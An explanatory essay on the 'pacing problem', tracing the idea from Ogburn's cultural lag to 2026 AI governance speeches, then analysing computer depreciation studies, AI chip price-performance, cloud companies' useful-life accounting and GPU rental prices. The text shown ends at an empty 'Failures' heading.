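# How fast computing becomes obsolete, and whether technological change outruns society's ability to govern it

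## The argument, its history and the terms it uses

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. People have said this about cars, nuclear weapons, medical research and the internet, and officials now regularly say it about artificial intelligence (AI). Computing is the usual example, because computers improve quickly and people often replace ones that still work.

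If the claim holds, a legislature that waits for a technology to settle down will always act too late, and there is a case for writing rules early or slowing the technology. If it holds only for some laws and technologies, hurried rules may impose heavy burdens without protecting anyone.

### The argument in five steps

People who make the argument rarely set it out in full. It has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

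1. Computing becomes obsolete quickly. The prices of old and new machines bear on this, and so do company accounts, failure records and the dates on which suppliers stop supporting a product. Long service lives and firm second-hand prices would count against it.
2. People expect change to be slower than it turns out to be. Psychologists can test this by asking volunteers to estimate a growing quantity, and anyone can test it by scoring forecasts that people wrote down in advance. If forecasters overshoot about as often as they undershoot, the step fails.
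3. Law-making takes years. Here the evidence is a set of dates, from the first proposal to the day a law takes effect. The total means little until someone compares it with the time a technology takes to reach ordinary users.
4. Rules therefore arrive late, or fit yesterday's technology. Case histories can show this, provided the collection includes laws that coped well. A list of failures cannot show how common failure is.
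5. Society should therefore act earlier, update its rules faster or slow the technology down. No measurement settles a "should", but economic models can compare the cost of acting in ignorance with the cost of waiting, and past attempts at each remedy have left a record.

The step most likely to fail is the inference that rules will come too late. Fast obsolescence and slow legislatures make a law out of date only if the law depends on a feature of the technology that has changed. A statute against fraud covers fraud by letter, telephone or chatbot, whereas a rule that names a particular file format may fail with the next product. The claim about people's expectations supports the argument less than it seems to, because perfect foresight would help legislators draft for future technology but would not shorten the legislative timetable. The recommendations are also hard to combine, since a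 legislature that acts earlier knows less when it acts.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn gave the idea its first systematic form in 1922 and called it cultural lag. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, by Briggle and Mitcham, describes it as the "maladjustment" that follows when connected parts of a culture change at different rates. In Ogburn's account, tools and machines usually change first, and the customs and laws that help people live with them change later. He also expected the maladjustment to grow. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he held that inventions accumulate roughly exponentially, because each new one adds to the stock that inventors can combine.

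Ogburn tried to measure a lag in years, which few later writers have attempted. His test case was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. Factories and railways had greatly increased injuries, yet an injured worker still had to sue the employer for negligence, and the courts gave employers strong defences. Ogburn had no accident statistics for the early years, so he applied a later death rate of about one per thousand to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870, which gave some 3,500 deaths a year. He thought this was enough to show that the country already needed compensation laws. Most industrial states had passed them by about 1915, so, counting from 1850–70, he put the lag at roughly half a century.

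The end of that interval is fairly firm, but Ogburn conceded that its beginning is a judgement. His explanation of the delay has little to do with the speed of machines. American legislators already had a model in Germany's 1884 compensation scheme. Ogburn attributed the delay to state legislatures that met only every second year, and to the fact that one class needed the change while society as a whole had to vote for it. A long lag can therefore be a sign of political resistance, and faster procedures would not necessarily shorten it.

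Critics attacked the concept as subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's reception, attributes its long life to the way it let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something. Briggle and Mitcham worry instead that the word "lag" suggests the slower part of a culture ought to catch up, when people might reasonably prefer to change the faster part. They also think the word hides the cases in which ideas or institutions changed first and technology followed.

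Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, shifted the emphasis from institutions to individuals. He coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, according to the Kirkus review of his 1970 book *Future Shock*. The term means the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. In the book, Toffler predicted that millions of "ordinary, psychologically normal people" would experience it before the end of the twentieth century. He called it a disease, while admitting that no medical index listed it.

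Toffler's evidence was weaker than his language suggested. A later critique on the website Resilience points out that he traced the growth of cities and energy use back to 1850 but took his economic growth rates from the boom of 1948 to 1965, which makes the acceleration look steeper. The mass breakdown he forecast also didn't clearly happen. A futurist who reread the book for APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) wrote that, in his opinion, people had proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast, though he granted that others could argue the reverse. Toffler's claim is about how people cope with change. People may fail to foresee a change and still adjust to it well, so evidence of resilience doesn't show whether they expect change to be slower than it is.

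In 1980 David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to steer before anyone knows its effects and hard to steer afterwards. The American law professor Gary Marchant later shaped the present debate with a chapter in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection he edited with Allenby and Herkert, two colleagues at Arizona State University. Ogburn had described law as late, and Marchant added that it was getting slower while technology sped up. Legislatures were gridlocked, agencies were slowed by their own procedures, and courts were taking longer to decide. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others fall under no meaningful rules at all.

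Marchant measured the speed of technology using curves that had risen exponentially for years, among them computing power, DNA sequencing, internet connections and nanotechnology patents. These are good measures of technical progress, but few laws regulate the number of transistors on a chip, so the curves don't measure how fast the regulated activity changed. One of his legal examples shows a failure of drafting rather than the effect of new technology. The US Congress tied the duties of areas with polluted air to a particular ozone standard, in a statute that also ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. A careful reader could have foreseen that the two provisions would conflict.

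Law can also move fast. Peter French's foreword to the same volume opens with the Luddites, English weavers who began smashing textile machines in 1811. Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence while the attacks were still going on. French tells the story to show how technology advanced regardless of the weavers' interests, but it shows equally well how quickly a government can legislate when it wants to.

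In the volume's introduction, Andrew Askland considers the objection that the law need not keep pace with technology. It could wait until a technology has a real effect on the public, and until then deal only with familiar matters such as contracts, injuries and consent to medical research. Askland gives two answers. The first is that lawyers and officials who follow a technology from the start will understand it better when they have to rule on it, and that starting late may itself delay a useful product. The second is the risk of lock-in, when so many other systems depend on a design that it is hard to change. The lock-in answer is stronger, but it applies only where early choices are hard to reverse, so it is not a general reason to legislate for every new product.

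Marchant has since put the case more sharply. In a 2018 interview, ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, he warned against writing statutes meant to last 20 years for technologies that nobody yet understands, "because they'll be obsolete in six months", and called for more adaptive governance. He gave no example of a statute becoming obsolete that fast. He also said that regulators traditionally ask whether a product is safe and whether it works, but new technologies raise questions about privacy and autonomy that fall outside both. Even an agency that acted quickly could lack the authority to address those questions.

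Officials repeated this claim through 2026. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened a meeting of governments in Geneva by warning that AI was "being deployed faster than anyone, including the people building it, can keep up" (The News International, *UN Chief warns AI is outpacing the world's ability to govern it*, 2026). In November he told the Security Council that AI was reshaping economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

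Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, was blunter. The text of his 24 June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), includes the sentence "Legislation will never keep up." His example was Buy Now Pay Later, a form of credit that lets shoppers pay in instalments, which took about six years to come under the FCA's formal authority. But Rathi added that the FCA had intervened sooner, so judging by a statute's date can overstate how long an activity went without any control.

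These speeches show what senior officials believe, but they contain almost no measurement. The speakers also drew different conclusions from the same premise. Guterres wanted common international baselines and independent oversight. Rathi concluded that detailed rules would no longer work in some areas and that the FCA should expect to use its system-wide powers more often, which is in a regulator's interest. In December, the British Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, named a different obstacle. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported his view that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI. If the problem is the limited reach of one country's law, passing that law sooner would not solve it.

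### Wear, obsolescence and end of support

"Obsolete" covers several different things in everyday speech, and arguments about pace often slide between them.

Wear is the loss of usefulness that occurs when a thing deteriorates or fails, as when a laptop battery that once lasted a day now lasts an hour. Obsolescence is the loss of usefulness or value in a thing that still works, because something better or cheaper exists or because support has ended. Digital cameras that worked as well as when they were bought became obsolete for many owners once their phones took better pictures. End of support is when a supplier stops issuing updates and repairs. A phone may still make calls after its maker stops sending security updates, but keeping bank details on it becomes increasingly risky.

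All three can lead to a new purchase, but only some purchases are evidence of technical progress. A company that replaces working computers because new ones do the same work with half the electricity provides such evidence, while one that replaces its computers every four years because they break shows only that they wear out. End of support is harder to interpret because the date is partly a business decision. A supplier can end support for a product that has no better successor, or support an old one for decades because customers will pay.

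Four speeds also need separate treatment: how fast the best available technology improves, how fast old technology loses value, how fast it leaves use, and how fast new technology spreads into ordinary use, which economists call diffusion. Askland conflates some of them in the introduction by supposing that anything consumers buy is already obsolete. A better model may well exist in a laboratory on the day of purchase, but the buyer may keep the one they bought for six years, and a neighbour may not buy any version for ten. A law on data privacy has to deal with the machines people use, so diffusion and retirement matter more to it than laboratory progress does, but a law on dangerous capabilities in the newest AI models has to follow developments in the laboratory.

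### Doubling times

Writers on computing usually express speed as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. The formula is

growth = 2^(t/d)

where t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time, both in the same unit. Growth here means the final quantity divided by the starting one, so a result of 8 means eight times as much.

AI provides a current example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. If a law takes three years to pass and the trend holds throughout, t/d is 36/3.6, or 10, and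 the horizon grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A time horizon of one hour when the bill was introduced would become 1,024 hours, about half a working year, by the time the law took effect.

The answer is very sensitive to d, which has changed over time. In a post on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave doubling times on METR's tasks of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over three years, a doubling time of 210 days produces growth of about 37 times, while one of 135 days produces about 277 times. An official who had projected the older trend would have badly underestimated the newer one, and an official who projects a doubling time of 3.6 months will overestimate growth if progress slows.

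The formula can be rearranged to calculate how long a safety margin will last. If a regulator sets a limit at eight times the level of today's best system, the best system will reach it after three doublings. That takes about 21 months if the level doubles every 210 days, and less than 11 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

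## Price studies of computers and AI chips

When a better or cheaper computer comes on the market, people pay less for the old one, even if it still runs as well. Resale prices are therefore the most direct measure of how fast computing becomes obsolete, and price guides for used personal computers (PCs) go back to 1985. It is hard to tell how much of a fall in price comes from obsolescence and how much from wear.

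### Separating price from quality

List prices don't show most of the fall in the price of computing. *Prices and Depreciation in the Market for Tablet Computers* (Byrne, Dunn and Pinto, 2016) gives the iPad as an example. In 2016, $729 bought an iPad with eight times the memory and double the processor cores and clock speed of a first-generation model that had cost the same.

One remedy is to follow the same model from one year to the next. In *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport found that the average PC price fell by about 11% a year between 1989 and 1992, but that the price of a given model fell by about 20% a year. This method still misses any improvement that arrives only in a new model.

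Economists therefore often use a hedonic index. They run a regression, which is a statistical fit, of price on features such as processor speed, memory and storage. The fit estimates how much each feature adds to the price, and the index then tracks the price of a machine whose features stay fixed. To measure what happens to old machines, they add age to the regression. Byrne and his co-authors used this equation for tablets:

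ln p = α + φa + γt + Σβz

Here p is the price of a used tablet, a is the number of months since that model first went on sale, t is the date in months, and z stands for the features, each with its own weight β. The constant α sets the overall level. The coefficient γ gives the monthly change in the price of a fixed set of features, and φ gives the additional loss for each month of the model's age.

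Byrne and colleagues estimated γ at −0.0232 from 4,049 prices of 209 tablet models between 2010 and 2014. Over twelve months, this multiplies the price by e^(12 × −0.0232), or 0.757, so quality-adjusted prices fell by about 24% a year. They estimated φ at −0.0093, which adds a loss of about 11% a year.

Price guides leave out broken tablets, however, so these figures cover only surviving tablets. The economists assumed that 18% of tablets go out of use each year and are then worth nothing. This raised the age-related loss from 11% to 27% a year, so more than half of the higher figure comes from that assumption.

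### PCs from 1985 to 2002

In the standard study of PCs, *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?* (2004), Doms, Dunn and colleagues analyzed 12,896 prices of used desktop PCs from guides based on dealer surveys. They found that a PC lost about half its remaining value with each year of use. In their main estimate, which leaves out general inflation, a PC kept 62.5% of its initial value after one year, 33.5% after two, 16.2% after three and about 3% after five.

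The economists tried six versions of the regression, and the total annual loss stayed between 46.9% and 51.9%. *Estimating computer depreciation using online auction data* (Antonopoulos and Sakellaris, 2011) used eBay sales of Dell computers and found a similar rate. A four-year-old machine sold for almost a tenth of the price of a new one, a loss of roughly 44% a year.

The reasons for the loss are less certain. In the main estimate by Doms and colleagues, the price of a fixed set of features fell by 32.7% a year, and the age of the model took off another 22.4% of what remained. When the economists instead used the official US price index for PCs, which fell more slowly, the two figures became 21.5% and 34.6%, but the total loss hardly changed.

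Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004) split the loss further. They attributed most of it to the falling cost of a replacement and the next largest share to obsolescence, which they defined narrowly as an old machine's declining usefulness as software and standards change. After accounting for both, they found that the effect of age itself was negligible. On the broader definition, a machine also becomes obsolete when something cheaper can replace it, so nearly all the loss they measured came from obsolescence rather than wear.

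That split calls for caution because such a regression has trouble separating obsolescence from age. Doms and colleagues point out that the processor generation, which can stand in for obsolescence, is closely correlated with the age of the model. But Antonopoulos and Sakellaris, who knew the age of each machine to the day, also found that age itself was unimportant.

### The slowdown after 2005

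Those results come from an unusually fast period. *Time Variation in Rates of Depreciation and Price Change for Personal Computers*, a preliminary paper by Byrne, Dunn and Pinto (2016), extends the desktop prices to 2014 and adds laptops and tablets. The table gives the paper's annual rates for desktops and laptops, and the last column combines the two effects. None of the figures allows for machines that have gone out of use.

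| Machine and period | Fall in quality-adjusted price | Loss from model age | Combined annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops, 1985–1994 | 33.7% | 7.7% | 39% |
| Desktops, 1995–2004 | 37.5% | 15.9% | 47% |
| Desktops, 2005–2014 | 12.0% | 13.9% | 24% |
| Laptops, 2001–2004 | 22.0% | 12.1% | 31% |
| Laptops, 2005–2014 | 17.4% | 9.2% | 25% |

The rate at which desktops lost value roughly halved. At the 1995–2004 rate, a surviving desktop lost half its price in about 13 months, and at the later rate it took two and a half years. Almost all of the change came from new machines, whose quality-adjusted prices fell more slowly, while the loss from model age barely changed.

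Part of this slowdown might be measurement error. Processor clock speeds levelled off after the mid-2000s while chips kept improving in other ways, so a regression that uses clock speed to measure processor quality misses some of the progress. Byrne and colleagues tested this by adding scores from standard performance tests for the roughly half of their desktops that had them. Over 1995–2014, the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices rose from 18.9% to 26.6% a year, while the loss from model age dropped from 18.7% to 10.1%. The combined loss is 34% a year either way, so the slower decline in resale values looks real, even if the slowdown in technical progress was milder than the raw figures suggest.

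The same economists found that desktops lost only about 6% of their value a year to model age around recessions, compared with 15.5% at other times. A machine's resale value depends partly on how eager its owners and their competitors are to upgrade, which depends on the economy as well as technical progress.

Official US statistics show an even sharper slowdown. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers*, prices fell at annual rates of roughly 10% to 35% in all but one quarter between the spring of 1978 and the end of 1980. The annual index in the bureau's *Gross domestic purchases* series (2017 = 100) barely changed between 2021, when it was 95.7, and 2025, when it was 95.3. The official figures probably understate progress. In the tablet study, PC prices in the national accounts fell by about 4% a year from 2010 to 2014, while the economists'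 own index for tablets fell by 24%.

Any figure for how fast computers become obsolete applies only to a particular period. A legislator who formed an impression of computing in 1999 would have been wrong about 2010.

### AI chips since 2023

The current series for AI chips comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. At that rate, price-performance (computing per inflation-adjusted dollar) doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* figures, updated on 5 November 2026, still give that rate.

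The calculation covers 24 chips. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

A chip therefore counts in proportion to the money buyers spend on it. The average can stay flat for a year while better chips are available, then jump when buyers switch to them. Epoch AI found this pattern. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Blackwell, the newest generation from the chip designer Nvidia. The 49% figure comes from fitting a smooth trend to what was essentially one change of generation, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%.

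An earlier study by Epoch AI found slower progress. It covered 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Developers train most large AI models on this type of chip. Performance per dollar grew by about 32% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month. Older estimates of the doubling time by other researchers ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

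Three differences in method help to explain the gap between 2.46 years and 1.7.

- **Period.** The later series begins in 2023, covers only three years and ends just after a jump. A series that stopped in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress.
- **Number format.** Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths, measured in bits. Shorter formats are less precise but need less computing, and, as Epoch AI notes in its data on AI hardware, developers have moved to them as manufacturers have built chips designed for them. The earlier study counted only 32-bit operations, so it gave no credit for that specialised hardware. The current series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so that 100 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers count the same as 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers.
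- **Weighting.** The earlier study counted every model once, however few people bought it for AI. The current series follows the money.

It is hard to say how much each contributes. Number format made little difference in the earlier study, where the 91 chips with 16-bit figures had a doubling time of about 2.3 years. But Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's recent GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did at launch in 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years over roughly nine years. Two chips can't establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that AI hardware was improving at something like the present rate well before 2023, and that the slower figure is partly due to including so many chips built for other purposes.

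Both series use the performance listed on specification sheets, but real workloads often achieve much less. Prices are also uncertain. For the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, though people often apply the name to any fast improvement in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to about two years. The usual modern version is that transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area of chip, doubles every two years, and it doesn't cover speed, price or usefulness.

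Moore's law is no longer a reliable timetable. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's interval was closer to two and a half years than two. Byrne and colleagues cite research showing that miniaturisation sped up in the early 1990s and slowed in the early 2000s, and they describe rapid improvement as "a regularity, not a law". Engineers still fit more transistors onto chips, but since clock speeds levelled off, the number of transistors has been a weaker guide to the performance a buyer gets.

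Neither the 1.7-year doubling time for AI chips nor the slow fall in PC prices after 2005 shows whether Moore's law still holds. Performance per dollar also rises when designers give more of a chip to the arithmetic that AI needs, or when a seller accepts a lower profit margin. An official who wants to know how quickly computing power will become affordable should look at price-performance directly.

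### What an old chip would be worth

The 49% figure gives a simple estimate of how fast an AI chip loses value. Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip, and a year later the same money buys 1.49 times as much performance. Anyone who wants the output of the old chip can now get it from new hardware for $30,000/1.49, or about $20,100, and has no reason to pay more than that for the old one. After t years the old chip is worth 1/1.49^t of its original price:

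- after one year, 67%, or about $20,100
- after two years, 45%, or about $13,500
- after three years, 30%, or about $9,100

All amounts are in constant dollars. The chip would keep 40% of its price after three years if growth were at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, and 22% if it were at the high end. By this measure, AI chips are losing about 33% of their value a year, which is close to the rate for PCs from 1985 to 2002, when their quality-adjusted price fell 35% a year after inflation.

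The example matches old and new chips only on output per dollar, which requires two large assumptions. The first is that buyers can get new chips at the listed price. If a buyer has to wait a year for one, an old chip that works today may be worth much more than 67% of its price.

Scarcity was a problem in 2026. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, US producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose by about 19% between January and May. The Bureau of Economic Analysis recorded computer prices rising at an annual rate of 13.9% in the first quarter. A Federal Reserve analysis (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as an increasingly binding constraint. Higher replacement prices raise the value of existing hardware, reversing the process by which old PCs lost most of their value.

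The second assumption is that old and new chips cost the same to power per unit of output. Suppose the work an old chip does in a year would cost $2,000 on new hardware, including electricity. If the old chip uses $500 of electricity, running it saves its owner $1,500 a year. If it uses $1,900, the owner saves only $100 and may prefer to use the space for better hardware. An old chip that needs more power than its replacement for the same work is therefore worth less than the formula implies.

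Scarcity and power costs push prices in opposite directions, so actual rents and resale values can be above or below the 30%. The formula also assumes that the old chip will last as many more years as a new one and can run the same software.

### Value and time in use

A machine can stay in use even when its price is low. Doms and colleagues wrote that little was known about when people retire their PCs. Their evidence was an industry analyst's remark that large firms replaced PCs every four years, and an estimate of 3.9 years based on investment patterns. Because they expected many PCs to move to less demanding work, they assumed an average life of five years.

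That assumption has a large effect on their results. PCs still in use lost only about 9% of their value a year to model age, but allowing for retired machines raised the figure to 22.4%. The assumption also implies that about 46% of PCs were still running after five years, when the average PC had lost about 97% of its value. Price guides don't record how many of those nearly worthless machines there really are.

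The figures for AI chips have the same limitation. Epoch AI counts chips in the quarter when their makers sell them, so its series does not show when data centres start or stop using them.

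## Accounts, rental markets and failure records of AI chips

In their accounts, most large cloud companies now assume that their servers will stay useful for five or six years. Since late 2025, critics have argued that the AI chips in those servers will be obsolete in two or three years. Both sides accept that new chips are much better than old ones, but they disagree about how soon an old chip stops being worth running, which can't be determined from a price-performance curve.

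### How useful life sets the yearly cost

A company doesn't count the whole price of a chip as an expense in the year it buys it. It spreads the price over the chip's useful life, and accountants call the yearly charge depreciation. The usual method, straight-line depreciation, charges the same amount every year:

yearly charge = (cost − residual value) / useful life

Residual value is what a company expects to get for a chip after it stops using it. If the residual value is zero, a $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over three years or $5,000 a year over six. The total is the same, but the longer life moves some of the cost into later years, which raises profit in the early ones.

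Cooper points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), an analysis for investors, that a good resale price narrows the gap in annual depreciation between a three-year and a six-year life. If a company plans to sell the chip after three years for $9,100, the value implied by price-performance growth of 49% a year, it should record about $7,000 a year in depreciation. That is not far above the $5,000 a year recorded by a company that runs the same chip for six years and scraps it.

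### The companies' estimates

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the useful lives they assume for servers. Cooper writes that the common assumption has risen from three or four years to five or six. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects the wording of Amazon's filings, and Hudson Labs has also collected the wording of Meta's.

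| Company and date | Change in useful life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, networking equipment from 5 to 6 | $3.6 billion lower |
| Amazon, January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | $3.2 billion lower |
| Amazon, January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment from 6 to 5 years | $1.4 billion higher |
| Meta, January 2025 | Most servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, from a range of 4 to 5 | $2.9 billion lower |

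In 2022 Amazon attributed the longer lives to better hardware, software and data-centre design. In its annual report, Amazon (2026) attributed the 2025 cut to the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. This is better evidence of faster obsolescence than a speech, because the change reduced the company's net income by $1.0 billion. But Amazon shortened the life of only part of its equipment, and only by a year. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost Cooper puts at about $920 million.

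Meta lengthened its estimate of useful life in the same month that Amazon shortened one. Critics took this as proof that managers can choose whatever estimate suits them. Cooper replies that US and international rules both define useful life as the time a company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly give different lives for the same chip. Amazon rents computing to customers who may want the newest hardware, while Meta uses its chips for its own products and so may have less reason to replace them. The two estimates can therefore legitimately differ in principle, but this doesn't show that either is right.

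Amazon made no further change in the filings that Hudson Labs covers, which run to the first quarter of 2026. That year Microsoft announced a change for buildings, spreading the cost of data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15 from July. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the change to "our operating history and expected use of these assets", according to CFO Dive. The change lowers Microsoft's depreciation but doesn't show how long its chips last. For equipment, theCUBE Research notes, Microsoft's annual report gives only a range of two to six years, so an outsider can't see which figure applies to AI chips.

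### The charge of understated costs

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the US housing collapse of 2008, made the accusation in November 2025. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and he called the practice a common fraud. He expected the chips to be obsolete in two or three years, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. The $176 billion estimate depends on the assumption that the chips have short lives, so it isn't evidence that they do.

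Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, made the fullest argument that AI chips have short lives. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, he argued that the chips last one to three years and that companies spread their cost over at least twice that long. As evidence of wear, he cited an unnamed Google architect, who said that a GPU running 60–70% of the time lasts one or two years, and three at most. As evidence of obsolescence, he noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run trained AI models four to five times as fast as its previous main product, the H100. He added that he was open to being wrong.

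Nvidia answered that companies put old chips to new uses. A company might first train its best models on a chip, then use it to run finished models, and later sell it to someone with simpler needs. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* describes this pattern for an A100, the generation before the H100. Its owner buys it in 2021 for training, then moves it to fast customer-facing work in 2024 and to cheap bulk work in 2026, which gives it a life of six or seven years.

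Kshirsagar replied in December 2025, in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, that this chain could break. He thought Nvidia was selling so many chips that there were too few buyers to absorb each generation before the next arrived. Newer chips also do more work per unit of electricity, which matters in a data centre that can't get more power. He argued that rents had already collapsed to little more than running costs, at $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100.

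Cooper defends the companies partly on the grounds that accounting eventually corrects an overestimate of a chip's life. Suppose a company has been spreading the cost of a $30,000 chip over six years and decides, after three, that the chip has only one year left. It records the remaining $15,000 as an expense in the fourth year, without restating past profits, and its managers have to explain the jump to investors. This discourages wild estimates, but it is a weak answer to Burry, whose complaint covers only three years. Managers can benefit from the higher profits first and explain the correction later, perhaps after some of them have left.

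Cooper also concedes part of the critics' case. International rules require a company to depreciate each major part of an asset over that part's own life, but US rules don't. He thinks early depreciation charges for AI infrastructure may therefore be too low, even if every company estimates honestly.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal separates what a company paid for a chip, what the chip earns in its business, what a buyer would pay for it today, and what the same computing would cost to buy new. By the last measure, Rajgopal writes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), a chip can be obsolete while it is still running. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. That may be true, but Rajgopal points out that the fact that a chip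 still works doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the chip was a good investment.

### Rents

Few companies sell used AI chips, so resale prices are a poor guide to what old chips are worth. But many companies rent them out by the hour, and rents show what customers will pay for an old chip when they could, in principle, rent a new one.

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two sets of H100 prices, in dollars per chip per hour, in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One is a composite that blends market prices with survey data and gives extra weight to the largest clouds. The other is the range that customers pay on one-year contracts.

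| Period | Composite | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the composite column fell by 57%, while the middle of the range in the contract column fell by 43%, from about $3 to $1.70. Kshirsagar's figure was a 70% fall from a peak of more than $8. SemiAnalysis says in *The Great GPU Shortage* that most customers rent for six months or more at privately negotiated prices, and that advertised prices often adjust late. The contract column is therefore probably closer to what most owners earned.

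Contract rents then recovered, rising by almost 40% in five months to about $2.35 in March 2026, and the range rose slightly again in April. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Kshirsagar had predicted that, once Blackwell chips were plentiful, an H100 in a data centre short of power would not be worth running at any rent. Blackwell chips had been arriving in volume for more than a year, but customers had already booked all the new capacity due before the late summer. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps to arrange deals, so it has some stake in an active market, but other trackers also show that rents have held up.

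In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour at specialist AI clouds, according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). H100 rents rose again in the last week of November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). None of these is a one-year contract price, so the $2.74 figure doesn't show a further rise from $2.35. But it is a healthy rent for a chip that customers have been renting since 2023 and that, on Burry's estimate, should be at or near the end of its life.

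The A100 has a longer rental record. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and six years later the rent was between $1.02 and $1.58, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), a newsletter article that compiles much of the evidence in this dispute. The rent fell by about 18% a year. If it had fallen by 33% a year, as the price-performance of new chips implies, an hour would now cost about 37 cents. The comparison is rough because the 33% rate comes from 2023–2025 and is adjusted for inflation, while the rents are not.

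Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs its owner about 40 cents an hour to run, mostly for space in a data centre. If so, Kshirsagar was wrong to call $1.35 little more than running costs, since it was more than three times as much. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed a contract in August 2026 that keeps some A100s in use until 2029.

Zeoli also objects to how the accounts spread a chip's cost over its life. His example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, and that customers rent for 70% of the hours in a year. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and he assumes about $12,000 in each of the next three. Half the money arrives in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year. He would prefer sum-of-years-digits depreciation, which charges more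 in the early years. For a six-year life, the numbers from 1 to 6 add up to 21, so the accountant charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on. The yearly charge falls from $11,400 in the first year to $1,900 in the last.

On this view, early profits can be too high even if six years is the right life for the chips. The effect is largest when a company is buying quickly, because most of its chips are then new. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of the cash a fleet earns if the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% if it doesn't grow.

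His example probably exaggerates how early the money comes in, though, because it uses short-term rents. An owner who rented out the same chip on a one-year contract at about $3 an hour would have earned roughly $16,000 in the first year for the same hours, or $23,000 if the customer paid for every hour of the year. Zeoli also notes that lenders want loans secured on GPUs repaid within three to five years, but a cautious lender would want that even if the chips lasted ten.

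Another common comparison is between the industry's revenue and its depreciation. Blockworks cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. This comparison can't show how long chips last, because the depreciation figure is already based on lives of five or six years. If the true lives were half as long, depreciation would be about $42 billion and the surplus would become a loss of about $17 billion. Revenue also has to cover electricity and staff.

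### Failures

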